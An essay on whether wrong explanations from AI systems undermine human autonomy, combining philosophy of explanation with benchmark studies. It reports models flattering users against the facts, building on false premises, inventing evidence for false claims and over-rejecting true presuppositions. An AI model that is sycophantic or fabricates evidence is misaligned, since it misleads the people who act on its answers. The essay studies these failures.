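# Wrong explanations from AI systems, human autonomy, and whether any system can be free of error

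## What explanations are and why errors in them matter for autonomy

An explanation answers the question of why something is so, or why someone made a decision, by citing facts, causes or reasons. Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now supply many explanations. A patient asks a chatbot why her new medicine makes her dizzy, and a bank's software attaches reasons to a refusal. People act on these answers, and some of the answers are wrong. Do wrong explanations threaten a person's autonomy, meaning her direction of her own decisions and actions? Could anyone build an AI system that never explains anything wrongly? The answers draw on philosophy, experiments with human decision makers and the theory of error in computer systems.

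Engineers built explanations into AI systems from early on. Martens, Shmueli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* that MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s, had a substantial explanation component. Many of today's models are too complex for anyone to understand directly, so developers often add a second algorithm that describes the behaviour of the first. Language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, can also give reasons in ordinary sentences, for their own output or for anything else a user asks about. In both cases the explanation is separate from what it explains, so it can be wrong.

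### A refused loan

Suppose a lender scores every applicant with one line of arithmetic:

score = 0.5 × income (in thousands) − 2 × number of missed payments

In this invented example, a lender approves anyone who scores at least 20 points. An applicant's income of 40 earns her 20 points, but two missed payments on her file take away 4, so she scores 16 and the lender refuses her. Both missed payments were another person's and ended up in her file by mistake. With a correct file, she would have scored exactly 20 and got the loan. Removing only one of them would have left her at 18, still too low. Real scoring models have more than these two inputs.

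She asks the lender why it refused her. The lender could truthfully reply that she scored 16, four short of the mark, because her file lists two missed payments. It could instead reply that it refused her because she missed two payments. This identifies the right part of the formula, and the score was calculated correctly, but the reply contains a false claim, since she didn't miss any payments. Or the lender could reply that she changes jobs too often. That may be true, but it didn't cause the refusal, because the formula doesn't take jobs into account.

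An explanation is *inaccurate* if it contains a false claim, such as "you missed two payments", or names the wrong cause or reason, such as "you change jobs too often". A *premise* is a claim that an explanation takes as given and builds on. Here, the premise is that the payments were hers. An explanation that rests on this premise is *falsely premised* because it starts from something untrue, even if all its reasoning is valid. An explanation of a system's output is *faithful* if it names what produced the output, whether or not the system's reasons were good.

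An explanation can therefore be faithful and still rest on a false premise, as "You missed two payments" does. Strictly, an entry in a file produced the refusal, not a missed payment, so "your file lists two missed payments" would be more accurate. But the looser wording has official standing in the US, where the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) publishes an interpretation of the rules on refusing credit. The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9* says the reasons a lender gives must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", even where the applicant may not see what a factor, such as the age of her car, has to do with her creditworthiness. A lender that refuses someone because of bad entries in her credit history must tell her that the reason was her delinquent credit obligations. In this case, such a notice would correctly identify the scored factor but wrongly say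 that the applicant had been delinquent. A lender can thus meet a legal requirement for faithfulness while relying on a false record.

### Explaining the system and explaining the world

An applicant who asks why she was refused credit has two questions. One is about the world (whether she missed payments and is a poor risk), and the other is about the system (what produced the refusal). Martens and colleagues draw the same distinction between asking why the system denied someone credit and asking why she is not creditworthy. They add that even data scientists with experience in causal inference have trouble separating causes inside a model from causes outside it.

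Research on faithfulness deals only with the system. In a widely used definition, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls an interpretation faithful when it accurately represents the reasoning process behind a model's prediction. The paper distinguishes this from plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. Its example is a judge who reads a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an account of the model's reasons. The paper argues that a convincing but unfaithful account may be the worst case, because the judge takes it for the model's real reasoning and the defendant bears the legal consequences. Faithfulness is also separate from whether the model was right. A definition by Camburu, quoted in *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), warns against confusing a faithful account of a model's decision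 with correct grounds for solving the task, which do not depend on the model.

Faithfulness also comes in degrees. The lender's formula has only two inputs, so a complete explanation fits on one line. An explanation of a large model has to approximate and leave things out, so Jacovi and Goldberg argue that it will differ from the model's actual reasoning for some inputs. They doubt that strict faithfulness can be achieved and call for graded measures instead. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem. Nobody can observe a model's decision process directly, so researchers rely on indirect tests, whose conclusions can vary across tasks and models.

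Whether an explanation describes the system or the world affects its numbers as well as its wording. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) shows this for Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing the credit for a result among its contributors. To explain a prediction, the method reveals the inputs one at a time, measures how much each changes the prediction, and averages these changes over every possible order. This requires an assumption about the inputs still hidden. The "interventional" version treats them as independent of the known ones. For a linear formula like the lender's, each input's share then equals its weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average value, so an input that the formula ignores gets no credit. The "observational" version takes correlations between the hidden and known inputs into account,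 so an ignored input can get credit because it is correlated with one the formula uses. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on health-survey data from 25,535 people to predict death within five years, leaving out body mass index. The observational version still gave body mass index some credit, while the interventional version gave it none.

They argue that neither version is right in general. For the question a refused borrower asks, they trained a model of loan default on records from the lending site LendingClub and had hypothetical applicants reset their top-ranked inputs to the average, one at a time, up to ten. The predicted risk fell much faster with interventional rankings. That result was almost guaranteed, because the test measured success by the model's own prediction, but that prediction is what decides the loan. For a question about the world, they took gene measurements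 from leukaemia patients, simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and found that the observational ranking recovered more of the 40. Neither version would have uncovered the mistake in the loan case, because both take the applicant's data, including the two missed payments, as given.

Even if a lender's formula predicts defaults very well and the explanation reports the formula exactly, the explanation may not show why people default. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) makes this argument about models in science, but it also applies to lending. Researchers check faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model, and reliability by comparing the model's predictions with what happened. Perfect results on both checks would still leave open whether the model arrives at its answers the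 way the world arrives at its outcomes. For example, missed payments may predict default because a lost job causes both, and examining the formula would not reveal this. That knowledge has to come from independent theory, other well-understood systems, or experiments.

Oh and Jin concede that reliable tracking is enough for prediction, and that a faithful account of a reliable model can suggest hypotheses worth testing if they have outside support. A lender may want only the prediction, but an applicant who asks why she is a bad risk wants more. The more basic problem in this case is that the file describes somebody else.

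### Whose decisions, and what autonomy means

Two decision makers rely on the lender's explanation. A loan officer who uses the system decides whether to let the refusal stand. The applicant decides what to do next, and she may dispute the file or look for a steadier job depending on which reply she got. With a chatbot, one person often has both roles, and so asks the question, reads the answer and is affected by the result.

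When the roles are separate, one person's mistake can harm the other. Martens and colleagues imagine a judge who consults a system that predicts reoffending. The system predicts a low risk, and its explanation lists unstable employment, lack of community support and a criminal record as the most important features. The judge throws out a plea agreement on the basis of that list alone. This can happen even when everything in the explanation is true, because an important feature may not push the prediction in the direction the reader assumes.

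The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002) starts from the idea that autonomous agents govern themselves, then shows how little philosophers agree on what self-government takes. On some accounts a person can hold false beliefs of all kinds and still be autonomous, while on others being out of touch with her real reasons counts against it. We can leave this dispute open and define autonomy as a person's direction of her own decisions and actions. Agency is the exercise of autonomy in practice, which includes forming aims, choosing means, acting, and contesting or correcting others' decisions. This is narrower than the general philosophical sense in the encyclopedia's *Agency*, which covers any exercise of the capacity to act.

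### The concern in the International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) contains the most official statement of the concern so far. It reviews the evidence with guidance from over 100 experts, including nominees from more than 30 countries. The report treats autonomy as a capacity for self-rule that involves authenticity and agency. Authenticity means that a person's values and motives are her own and do not come from manipulation or deception. Agency means that she has the opportunity, ability and freedom to act on her choices. Competence (understanding, planning, self-regulation) supports both. On this account, poor information threatens authenticity by distorting the beliefs and values that people form, and it threatens competence by getting in the way of informed reasoning.

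Bengio and colleagues single out two ways in which AI systems make information worse. One is hallucination, in which a language model produces plausible, confidently stated falsehoods. Their documented examples include nonexistent legal precedents and a nonexistent reduced fare for bereaved passengers. The other is sycophancy, in which a model tends to give answers that reflect a user's stated preferences at the expense of the facts. If the applicant tells a chatbot that her income must have been the problem, the sycophantic answer is that it was. They conclude that such errors and biased answers can impair people's ability to make informed decisions.

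The evidence in the review justifies the cautious phrase "can impair." Bengio and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a definition of autonomy in interactions between people and AI systems, and that its effects are hard to observe. They credit AI systems with making medicine and public health easier to understand. They also find that hallucinations had generally become less likely over the year before the review, but that systems still commonly made mistakes on complex tasks and no combination of methods made them reliable enough for critical uses. In one study they cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of medical questions. In another, tuning language models to sound warm or empathetic made them 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as validating incorrect beliefs. These figures don't show how many people decided differently because of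 wrong answers, or whether a person who relies on a wrong answer to make a decision has thereby lost any autonomy.

The loan case leaves three questions open. Does a wrong explanation reduce the applicant's autonomy, or does she still govern herself, but with worse information? Can she or the loan officer detect the error, when a reply about job changes looks as reasonable as one about missed payments? And could any system be free of wrong explanations? The lender's formula was about as simple as a system can be, its arithmetic was correct, and anyone could have reported its workings in full. The explanation "you missed two payments" was still false, because two entries were in the wrong file.

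## Explanations that rest on a false premise

Philosophers of science have argued for decades over whether a false premise weakens an explanation or destroys it. In *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, Hempel and Oppenheim (1948) took the stricter view. They held that a scientific answer to a "why?" question must meet four conditions. The description of the event must follow logically from the explaining statements. Those statements must include at least one general law that the derivation needs, they must be testable by observation or experiment, and they must be true.

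Hempel and Oppenheim held that an explanation must be true, even though good evidence is the most that anyone can have. They considered requiring only good evidence but rejected that condition. Suppose scientists explain an event with a well-supported theory, and later findings overturn the theory. If good support were enough, the account would have been a correct explanation until the new findings came in. Hempel and Oppenheim thought it more natural to say that the account was never correct, although scientists once had good reason to believe it. They used the term "potential explanation" for an account that meets the other conditions, whether or not it is true. "You missed two payments", told to a borrower who missed none, is at most a potential explanation. People ordinarily call both kinds explanations, and that broader usage is convenient here because people act on both.

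### Questions that call for a correction

Sometimes the question itself contains the falsehood. Van Fraassen (1980), in *The Pragmatic Theory of Explanation*, describes a guest on a terrace who grumbles, "Why must that tower have such a long shadow?" His host takes the complaint as a real question and begins a story about an ancestor who died on the scaffold. A physicist would have explained the shadow by the tower's height and the angle of the sun.

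Van Fraassen's theory divides a why-question into a topic (the shadow is long), a set of alternatives (it could have been shorter) and a relevance relation, which determines what sort of thing counts as an answer, such as physical causes for the physicist or family history for the host. The question presupposes that the topic is true, that the alternatives are false, and that some relevant truth exists. A direct answer has the form "this rather than that, because of A", so it also asserts the topic. If the topic is false, every direct answer is false too, however well chosen A is, and the right response is to reject the question and say that the shadow isn't long.

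Rejecting questions that rest on a false premise has mattered in science. Followers of Aristotle asked what keeps a body moving once nothing pushes it. Under Newton's physics, that question has a false premise, because a moving body keeps moving unless something slows it. *The Pragmatics of explanation* (Cani, 2016) treats the rejection of questions as one of two traditional problems that van Fraassen set out to solve, and points out that he makes rejection depend on context. On his account, a question arises for people when what they already accept supports its presuppositions. Two people who share a false belief can therefore ask and answer questions based on it without either seeing anything to reject.

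The relevance relation can also be wrong. Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected in 1987 that van Fraassen puts no limit on what this relation can be. Someone could ask why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day that year, take the influence of the stars as the relevant relation, and accept a true description of the planets' positions as the answer. Kitcher and Salmon thought the question should be rejected. Even if the description were true, the question would rest on the unspoken false premise that the planets had anything to do with when Kennedy died.

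### Falsehoods that seem to explain

Some explanations in physics textbooks are hard to reconcile with the truth condition. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure and volume of a gas to its amount and temperature. It is usually derived by treating molecules as points that take up no room and don't attract one another, which isn't true of any real gas. Yet the law seems to explain why the pressure of air about doubles when someone slowly squeezes it into half the space. For nitrogen at room temperature and ordinary pressure, the law is off by less than a tenth of a percent. At a thousand atmospheres, the gas fills roughly twice the volume that the law gives.

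The philosopher Catherine Elgin defends such cases in *True Enough* (2017) and calls them felicitous falsehoods. No real gas is ideal, but the ideal gas model isolates a pattern that real gases share, and for many purposes the difference is too small to matter. She argues that if only strict truths could contribute to understanding, we would have to reject much of our best science.

A defender of the truth condition can reply that the explanation relies on a true statement, which is that the size and attraction of the molecules make almost no difference to this gas at this pressure. What the user knows also matters. A physicist knows that the ideal gas law is false and roughly where it breaks down, so she will use another formula for a high-pressure tank. Someone who unknowingly relies on a false premise doesn't know when it will fail. The same sentence can therefore be a harmless idealisation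 for a physicist and a false premise for a student who takes it literally. This reply leaves most of Elgin's defence intact, but it keeps the defence from covering mistakes that nobody has noticed.

Like the lender's formula, a superseded theory can predict well without explaining. Mars sometimes appears to turn back on its path across the stars. Ptolemy's astronomy, with the Earth at the centre, attributed this to Mars moving on a small circle whose own centre travelled around the Earth. Astronomers used his system for well over a thousand years, and it was accurate enough to predict where Mars would be. But it was wrong about the cause of the apparent reversal, which happens because the Earth, on its shorter orbit, overtakes Mars.

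A right answer can come from a false step. Striking out the two sixes in 16/64 leaves 1/4, which is correct, but the rule that one may strike out any digit shared by the top and bottom is false. Anyone who trusts the rule because it worked here will also wrongly turn 12/24 into 1/4.

### How a falsehood gets in and travels

Valid reasoning guarantees a true conclusion only if the premises are true. Here is an invented example. Bigleaf hydrangeas tend to bloom blue in acidic soil and pink in alkaline soil, and lime makes soil more alkaline. A gardener who has this backwards asks a chatbot why the lime she spread turned her hydrangeas blue. The chatbot could reason as follows:

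1. Soil treated with lime is acidic.
2. Hydrangeas bloom blue in acidic soil.
3. So hydrangeas bloom blue in soil treated with lime.

Line 2 is a fair rule of thumb, and line 3 follows from the first two lines, but line 3 is false because line 1 is false. A gardener who acts on this conclusion will spread more lime to keep the flowers blue, which will tend to turn them pink.

Line 1 came from her question, but it could have come from a record, such as a garden log in which someone swapped the soil readings from before and after the liming. The chatbot could also have written earlier in the conversation that lime is acidic and then built on its own mistake. General knowledge of chemistry is enough to correct the question. Correcting the log may require a new soil test, and to correct its own mistake, the chatbot has to recheck text it has already treated as settled.

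### How AI systems handle false questions

In April 2025 people discovered that Google's AI Overviews, the automatic answers at the top of search results, would explain sayings that didn't exist if they typed an invented phrase followed by the word "meaning". The best-known example, reported in Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms*, is "You can't lick a badger twice", which supposedly meant that you can't trick someone a second time. Willison (2025) made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and got a serious explanation about how a harmless creature can't stop a destructive event. According to the WIRED report that drew attention to the problem, quoted in *Hallucinated proverbs* (Zwicky, 2025), the answers also described how the sayings had supposedly arisen.

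These answers were decent guesses at what such phrases might mean, and a friend might have offered much the same after admitting they had never heard the saying. But the answers rested on the false premise that people actually used the sayings, so any account of their origin had to be wrong. Android Authority's *Hilarious gibberish or AI's fatal flaw* (2025) notes that Google labelled the feature experimental. We can't estimate a failure rate from the episode, because people shared the funny failures and nobody counted the searches that went well.

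Measuring how often models accept a false premise requires a large set of questions with known answers. Older sets such as CREPE, which uses questions from the website Reddit, served this purpose for earlier models. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) tested six models from 2025 on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Each claim became five requests, ranging from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting the claim. The models were tested with and without reasoning, meaning the intermediate steps that some models write out before they answer. Another language model judged whether each response agreed with the claim, and its judgments matched the majority view of three human annotators well.

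With reasoning switched on, the models failed to challenge 26% to 42% of the false claims, averaged over all five kinds of request, including the neutral one. When the user demanded an article with evidence, they failed to challenge 37% to 70%. Reasoning raised overall accuracy by only 2 to 11 percentage points. In Qwen 3 8B, one of the smaller models, part of the gain seems to come from disagreeing more often, since its accuracy on false claims rose from 55% to 67% while its accuracy on true claims fell from 77% to 70%.

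Patients' questions are a harder test, because the mistake is often part of a detailed personal story. For *Cancer-Myth* (first released in 2025), Zhu, Chen and colleagues had three cancer physicians assess language models' answers to real patients' questions. The answers were generally accurate, but the models often missed false presuppositions. The team then built a set of 585 expert-verified cancer questions that each contain a false presupposition. In the paper's current version, none of the tested models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet, corrected more than 43% of them. The team designed the questions to trip models up, so the results don't show how often models fail on patients' ordinary questions.

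Newer models do better on some tests. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card, reports the results of the company's own test of whether its Claude models reject false premises. Claude Mythos Preview rejected 80.0% of them, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had made the test harder, so these figures aren't comparable with those for earlier generations.

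*BullshitBench v2*, an independent test by Peter Gostev, gave similar results. It has 100 nonsense prompts from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. Some apply a real mechanism where it doesn't belong or mention a plausible framework that doesn't exist. According to The Stack's *Claude is much better at calling bull on nonsense prompts*, models from every vendor accepted such prompts at least half the time until the second half of 2025. Towards the end of that year, Claude models began to push back more than 70% of the time. But *BullshitBench v2: A Methodology Critique* objects that the scoring heavily rewards a flat refusal to engage, so the score reflects a model's style of answering as well as its ability to spot nonsense. I find the objection persuasive, partly because all 100 prompts are nonsense, so a model that rejected everything would get a perfect score.

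### The cost of suspicion

A model that objects more often will catch more false premises but also object to more true ones. Zhu and colleagues measured this with 150 further cancer questions in which physicians had found no false presupposition. When they optimised the instructions to make a model more careful, the model corrected up to 80% of the false presuppositions, but it also wrongly found them in 41% of the sound questions. Its performance on other medical tests dropped by a tenth.

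*Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) reports the same trade-off across four sets of questions and several families of models. It compares plain questioning with methods that warn the model about false presuppositions, check each presupposition separately or retrain the model. In almost every setting, methods that did better on questions with false presuppositions did worse on questions with true ones.

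The weak point was fact-checking. When Wang and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Flash a web search and asked it to judge presuppositions from the cancer questions one by one, it rejected 96 of 100 false ones but accepted only 36 of 116 true ones. It did better on simple facts from the database Wikidata, rejecting 281 of 300 false presuppositions and accepting 229 of 300 true ones. The checkers tended to reject whatever they couldn't confirm, so they made false claims of their own when they called true presuppositions false.

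How much this matters depends on how often people ask false questions. Wang and colleagues sorted 100 questions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and found false presuppositions in about 13. They then weighted each method's scores accordingly:

expected score = 0.13 × score on false questions + 0.87 × score on sound questions

By this measure plain questioning came out best, although it rarely catches a false presupposition.

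Suppose that a chatbot performs at the rates from *Cancer-Myth*, catching 80% of false presuppositions and wrongly objecting to 41% of sound questions. If 13% of 1,000 questions have a false presupposition, it will make 104 deserved corrections and about 357 undeserved ones, so more than three quarters of its corrections will be wrong. This is only an illustration, since the 80% comes from questions designed to mislead and the 13% from a small sample of general chat. Wang and colleagues expect a higher share of questions with false presuppositions in medicine and law, where lay people know less. Their formula also gives equal weight to a point lost on these questions and a point lost on sound ones, but the first might matter more to a patient who gives up a treatment because of an uncorrected myth.

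Better fact-checking wouldn't catch every misguided question, because some contain no false statement. A programmer might ask how to get the last three characters of a file name when she wants the file's extension. Her question is valid and can be answered correctly, but the method will fail on any extension that isn't three letters long. *XYBench* (September 2026), a set of test questions, targets misconceptions about how to break a problem down and which method will solve it. It argues that checking whether statements are true can't detect these misconceptions. Kitcher and Salmon's astrologer made a related mistake, though his facts about the planets could all have been right.

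### Flawed records and earlier mistakes

False premises in data have had less testing. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes a test in which the model analysed a dataset with existing code. Either the data contained a planted flaw, such as missing values, or the code mishandled the data, for instance by turning broken measurements into zeros. Opus 5 noticed the problem every time, as did two earlier Claude models. That is a good result for this kind of error, but Anthropic was testing its own model and describes the errors as obvious. A missing value is visible in the data, whereas nothing in the refused borrower's file showed that the missed payments weren't hers. It is harder to say whether any system could certify such a premise.

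The best evidence on how a model builds on its own earlier output comes from Sathyanathan and colleagues. They read 240 responses in which GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B had supported false claims, along with the reasoning before each answer. In 57% of the responses, the model had expressed uncertainty while reasoning. In 82% of those cases, it then made small errors as it gathered supporting evidence, and later steps built on those errors to reach a confident and coherent conclusion.

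Sathyanathan and colleagues suggest that factual questions give fewer signs of error than mathematics does, where a bad step often leads to a visible contradiction. They also suspect that sycophancy contributed. In 43% of the responses, the model presented evidence selectively, left out contrary evidence or misrepresented facts. In about 12%, it invented evidence, almost always when the user asked for an article or report supporting the claim.

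## Whether acting on a false belief makes a person less autonomous

A person who acts on a chatbot's wrong answer still makes her own decision. Nobody forces her, and she may think it over carefully first. It therefore takes an argument to show that the answer made her less autonomous. The usual one goes like this:

1. Inaccurate explanations cause people to believe falsehoods.
2. Some of these falsehoods hide a deal-breaker, meaning a fact that would have changed the person's decision had she known it.
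3. A person who decides without knowing about a deal-breaker doesn't fully direct her own decision.
4. Autonomy is a person's direction of her own decisions and actions.
5. So some inaccurate explanations reduce people's autonomy.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it has to reject a premise. Experiments can test whether wrong explanations mislead people and change what they decide. The definition of autonomy is broad enough for almost any philosopher to accept. The dispute is about line 3, the claim that missing a deal-breaker makes a decision less self-directed.

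Suppose the lender tells the refused borrower that she changes jobs too often, and she believes it. A week later another employer offers her an income of 48 thousand instead of her present 40 thousand. She turns it down, hoping that a steadier work history will get her the loan. But the lender's formula ignores job changes and rewards income. The new job would have earned her 24 points, and even after losing 4 for the two payments that weren't hers, she would have scored 20 and got the loan.

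### The case for the disputed premise

Taylor (2024), in *Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs, and Ignorance*, calls the disputed premise the Standard View and makes a good case for it before rejecting it. The view is widespread in medical ethics. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, in their 1986 history of informed consent, wrote that an action is less than fully autonomous to the extent that the person's understanding of it rests on relevant false beliefs. Many people justify informed consent on this basis, since patients who don't know a treatment's risks can't choose it autonomously.

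Taylor's main example is a man with high blood pressure who tells his physician that he will only take medicine with no sexual side effects. She thinks he badly needs treatment, so she prescribes a drug she knows often causes erectile dysfunction and tells him it doesn't. He takes it. Most people would agree that he didn't fully direct himself here, but the example leaves open whether that is because his physician controlled him or simply because he had a false belief.

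An example from the philosopher Tom Dougherty, who was writing about consent, seems to separate these two explanations. Taylor adapts it to autonomy. Candace asks Courtney to store a pair of antique skis that once belonged to Joseph Stalin, and Courtney refuses to store anything that belonged to a dictator. In one version, Candace knows both facts and doesn't mention Stalin. In the other, neither woman knows where the skis came from, so Candace has done nothing wrong. Courtney's state of mind is the same in both versions. If she lacked autonomy in the first, it seems she must also lack it in the second, and the cause must be her ignorance of a fact that would have made her refuse.

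Sarah Buss, who wrote the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on autonomy, gives a reason why ignorance might make a person less autonomous. If a person does one thing because she thinks it is a way of *not* doing another, when it actually amounts to doing the other, then in one obvious sense she hasn't authorised what she is doing. Courtney authorised herself to store some old skis, but not to store a dictator's skis. The borrower authorised herself to turn down a job for the sake of the loan, but she was actually turning down the loan. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin thought this was the strongest reason for saying that a deceived person's decision isn't her own. He also noticed that it applies to mistakes that don't result from deception.

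Buss offers this point in support of theories on which people govern themselves only if they can recognise and respond to the reasons they really have. Other theories require only that a person's motives fit with their higher-order desires or values, or that the person can reason from their beliefs and adjust their motives accordingly. According to *Autonomy and Orthonomy*, contemporary theories typically allow that a person can hold false beliefs and still be autonomous. The premise that false beliefs undermine autonomy is therefore less standard in the theory of autonomy than in medical ethics.

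### Campaigners, believers and raccoons

Taylor defends his "Revisionary View", on which a false belief doesn't in itself reduce autonomy, even if it concerns a deal-breaker. His first example is the Canadian Health Coalition, which campaigns against paying people for blood plasma because some or all of its members believe that payment would make the supply less safe, less free to patients and less self-sufficient. Taylor, who has written a book in favour of payment, thinks they are wrong on every count. Yet they seem entirely self-directed, since they set their own goals, work out the steps and carry them out. The example still works if Taylor is the one who is wrong, because he is then campaigning on a false belief and seems no less self-directed than they do.

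Jehovah's Witnesses refuse blood transfusions because they believe that the Bible forbids them, and Catholics accept transfusions because they believe that it doesn't. At least one of these beliefs is false, but it would be odd to conclude that the people who hold it can't make their own medical decisions. Taylor adds that a mistaken campaigner could satisfy several leading theories of autonomy. She could want to be moved by the desire that moves her, as Harry Frankfurt requires. Her preferences could fit with the rest of what she wants and accepts, as Laura Waddell Ekstrom requires. John Christman requires her to be minimally rational when she reflects on how her desires arose, but he explicitly doesn't require her beliefs to rest on good evidence.

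Each side has examples and theorists to support it. Taylor tries to settle the dispute with a story based loosely on real events in Ohio. Seamus grew up in Scotland and knew North American animals only from Disney cartoons, so he believed that raccoons were about the size of chipmunks, three to five inches long. When he first met ordinary raccoons in America, he thought they were over a hundred times too big and called the police to report monstrous raccoons.

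The raccoons' real size was a deal-breaker, because Seamus wouldn't have called if he had known they were normal-sized. On the Standard View, then, he didn't fully direct himself. Taylor thinks this view must be wrong, because whether Seamus directed himself is a question about Seamus, while the falsity of his belief depends on how big raccoons are.

He makes the same point with the example of the patient. Suppose the drug really has no sexual side effects, so everything the physician says is true. The patient's mind is the same as in the original story, but on the Standard View he can now be fully autonomous, only because the drug is different.

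This damages the argument from the skis, which assumed that Courtney's autonomy depends only on her state of mind. If Stalin had never owned them, her state of mind would again be the same, and nobody would say that she lacked autonomy in storing ordinary skis. If her state of mind alone determined her autonomy, she would be autonomous in every version of the case or in none.

Buss's argument fares better because it concerns whether what a person did matches what she authorised, which depends on the world as well as on her. Similarly, whether a woman knows that the pharmacy is open depends partly on the pharmacy, but her knowing it is still a fact about her. Taylor does allow outside facts to affect a person's autonomy if they make essential reference to her mental states. The fact that Seamus is *mistaken* about the size of raccoons meets this condition, though the size itself does not,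 and the mistake is what a defender of the Standard View needs. *Autonomy and Orthonomy* argues that autonomy does depend on responsiveness to reasons, against a more general form of Taylor's complaint, that outside requirements of this kind take the self out of self-government.

### Autonomy without success

Another of Taylor's objections is harder to answer. A deal-breaker can be a fact about an alternative as well as a fact about the thing chosen. Someone pays for a brand-name medicine, unaware that her insurance would have covered a chemically identical generic. Someone else agrees to date Jill without knowing that Jack, whom she would prefer, is willing to date her. Both would have decided differently had they known, so on the Standard View neither is fully autonomous. The same is true of anyone who misses her best option because she didn't know about it.

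Taylor argues that this turns autonomy into a success concept, one that applies only when things go well. People often choose worse options than they could have had, and they still choose for themselves. The Standard View allows for bad luck. A patient who understands that an operation might fail can be autonomous in having it even if it does fail. But she has to be right about the odds, and Taylor thinks even that requirement is too strict.

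A defender could limit the view to facts about the chosen thing itself. That would deal with Jack and the generic medicine, but the skis would be hard to include, because nobody could discover by examining them that they had once belonged to Stalin. The limited view would also leave out the borrower, because she didn't know how the lender would have treated the new job, and there was nothing wrong with her present one.

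### Three physicians

If false belief doesn't deprive the deceived patient of autonomy, something else must. Taylor identifies it by comparing three physicians who prescribe the same drug to the same kind of patient, who ends up with the same false belief in each case.

One physician knows about the side effect but lies to her patient about it because she has decided that he will take the drug. Another mistakenly believes that the drug has no sexual side effects and tells her patient so. The third is lazy. She gives her patient a list of side effects, compiled by someone else, that accidentally omits this one. She knows that it is missing but can't be bothered to mention it, and she doesn't care whether he takes the drug.

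Taylor holds that only the liar takes over her patient's decision. The mistaken physician gives her patient the facts as she understands them and leaves the choice to him. The lazy physician also leaves the choice to her patient, even though she knows he is missing something. Taylor argues that if their patients asked them directly, the liar would lie again because she wants a particular decision, while the lazy physician would tell the truth.

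On Taylor's account, one person usurps another's autonomy only if she intends to control his decision and he decides as he does because of what she did to control it. Knowing that he is about to act on a false belief isn't enough. This result is uncomfortable, since the lazy physician's patient gets exactly the side effect he refused to risk. But Taylor's claim is only about autonomy, and the physician may have wronged her patient in some other way.

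In *False Beliefs and the Epistemic Conditions for Autonomy*, Jovchevski takes a position between the two views. He argues that having false beliefs isn't enough to make a person's action non-autonomous, but that acting on some kinds of false belief is enough if the belief results from someone else's intention to make the person fall short of the ideal of instrumental rationality (roughly, choosing effective means to one's ends). He also thinks a person can be manipulated and still be autonomous.

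### Consent can fail where autonomy doesn't

If ignorance doesn't reduce autonomy, as the Revisionary View holds, it is hard to see why doctors should inform patients at all. Taylor answers that consent requires more knowledge than autonomy does.

Taylor imagines a patient whose religion forbids anyone to break human skin on purpose. She agrees to a biopsy of a growth on her lung, thinking it only involves a tube down her throat. Her doctor doesn't know she has misunderstood and makes an incision. Taylor holds that she directed herself throughout, so she was autonomous in trying to consent. But when she wakes, she can rightly say that she never consented to an incision. Her attempt to consent failed, much as an attempt to marry fails if someone says the wrong words at a ceremony that requires particular ones.

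Consent depends on the world being a certain way. An autonomous decision is an attempt to make the world a certain way, and it is still the person's own if the attempt fails. Being wrong about the nature of a procedure can therefore defeat consent, and so can being wrong about other properties of what one agrees to, such as who used to own the skis. But Taylor excludes facts about alternatives, so a person who agrees to date Jill without knowing that Jack is available does consent to date Jill. According to Taylor, Dougherty would hold that the biopsy patient did consent, and Taylor thinks this confuses whether she consented with whether the doctor is to blame.

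A person can also give genuine consent without being autonomous. Suppose Jenny gets someone to date Jill by lying that Jack is unavailable. That person has no false belief about Jill or the date, so her consent is genuine, but Jenny has directed her decision. Taylor concludes that medicine should aim for both consent and autonomy, which he calls autonomous consent. A concern for autonomy alone can't justify the duty to inform, because an uninformed patient can be autonomous. He leaves open whether the patient's well-being or respect for her as a person can justify it instead.

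This partly explains why wrong explanations are bad on the Revisionary View. If a chatbot tells a patient that a lung biopsy never involves an incision, she may sign the form without consenting to what the surgeon does. But the borrower didn't consent to anything when she declined a job. On Taylor's view, an honest mistake about job changes could lose her the loan without affecting her consent or her autonomy.

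### Beliefs that a person needs in order to get what she wants

Other philosophers think Taylor's view leaves out an important part of self-direction, the link between a person's aims and her actions. In *Autonomy and False Beliefs* (2013), Suzy Killmister argued that however autonomous someone's motives are, her action isn't autonomous unless it is "appropriately connected to the motivation behind it." Similarly, Alfred Mele held that a person is informationally cut off from autonomous action if what she knows and doesn't know leaves her with no control over whether her efforts succeed.

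Killmister's later theory divides autonomy into parts, so a mistake can damage one and leave the others intact. Mitchell-Yellin's review of her 2017 book, *Taking the Measure of Autonomy*, describes four. Self-definition is how coherent a person's values, beliefs and goals are. Self-realisation is forming intentions that respect her deliberation and carrying them out. Self-unification is acting in line with her values. Self-constitution is the extent to which she takes on commitments at all. A person who fails to do as she intends because of a false belief falls short in self-realisation. The borrower could fail in this way and still have perfectly coherent values and be as willing to deliberate as before.

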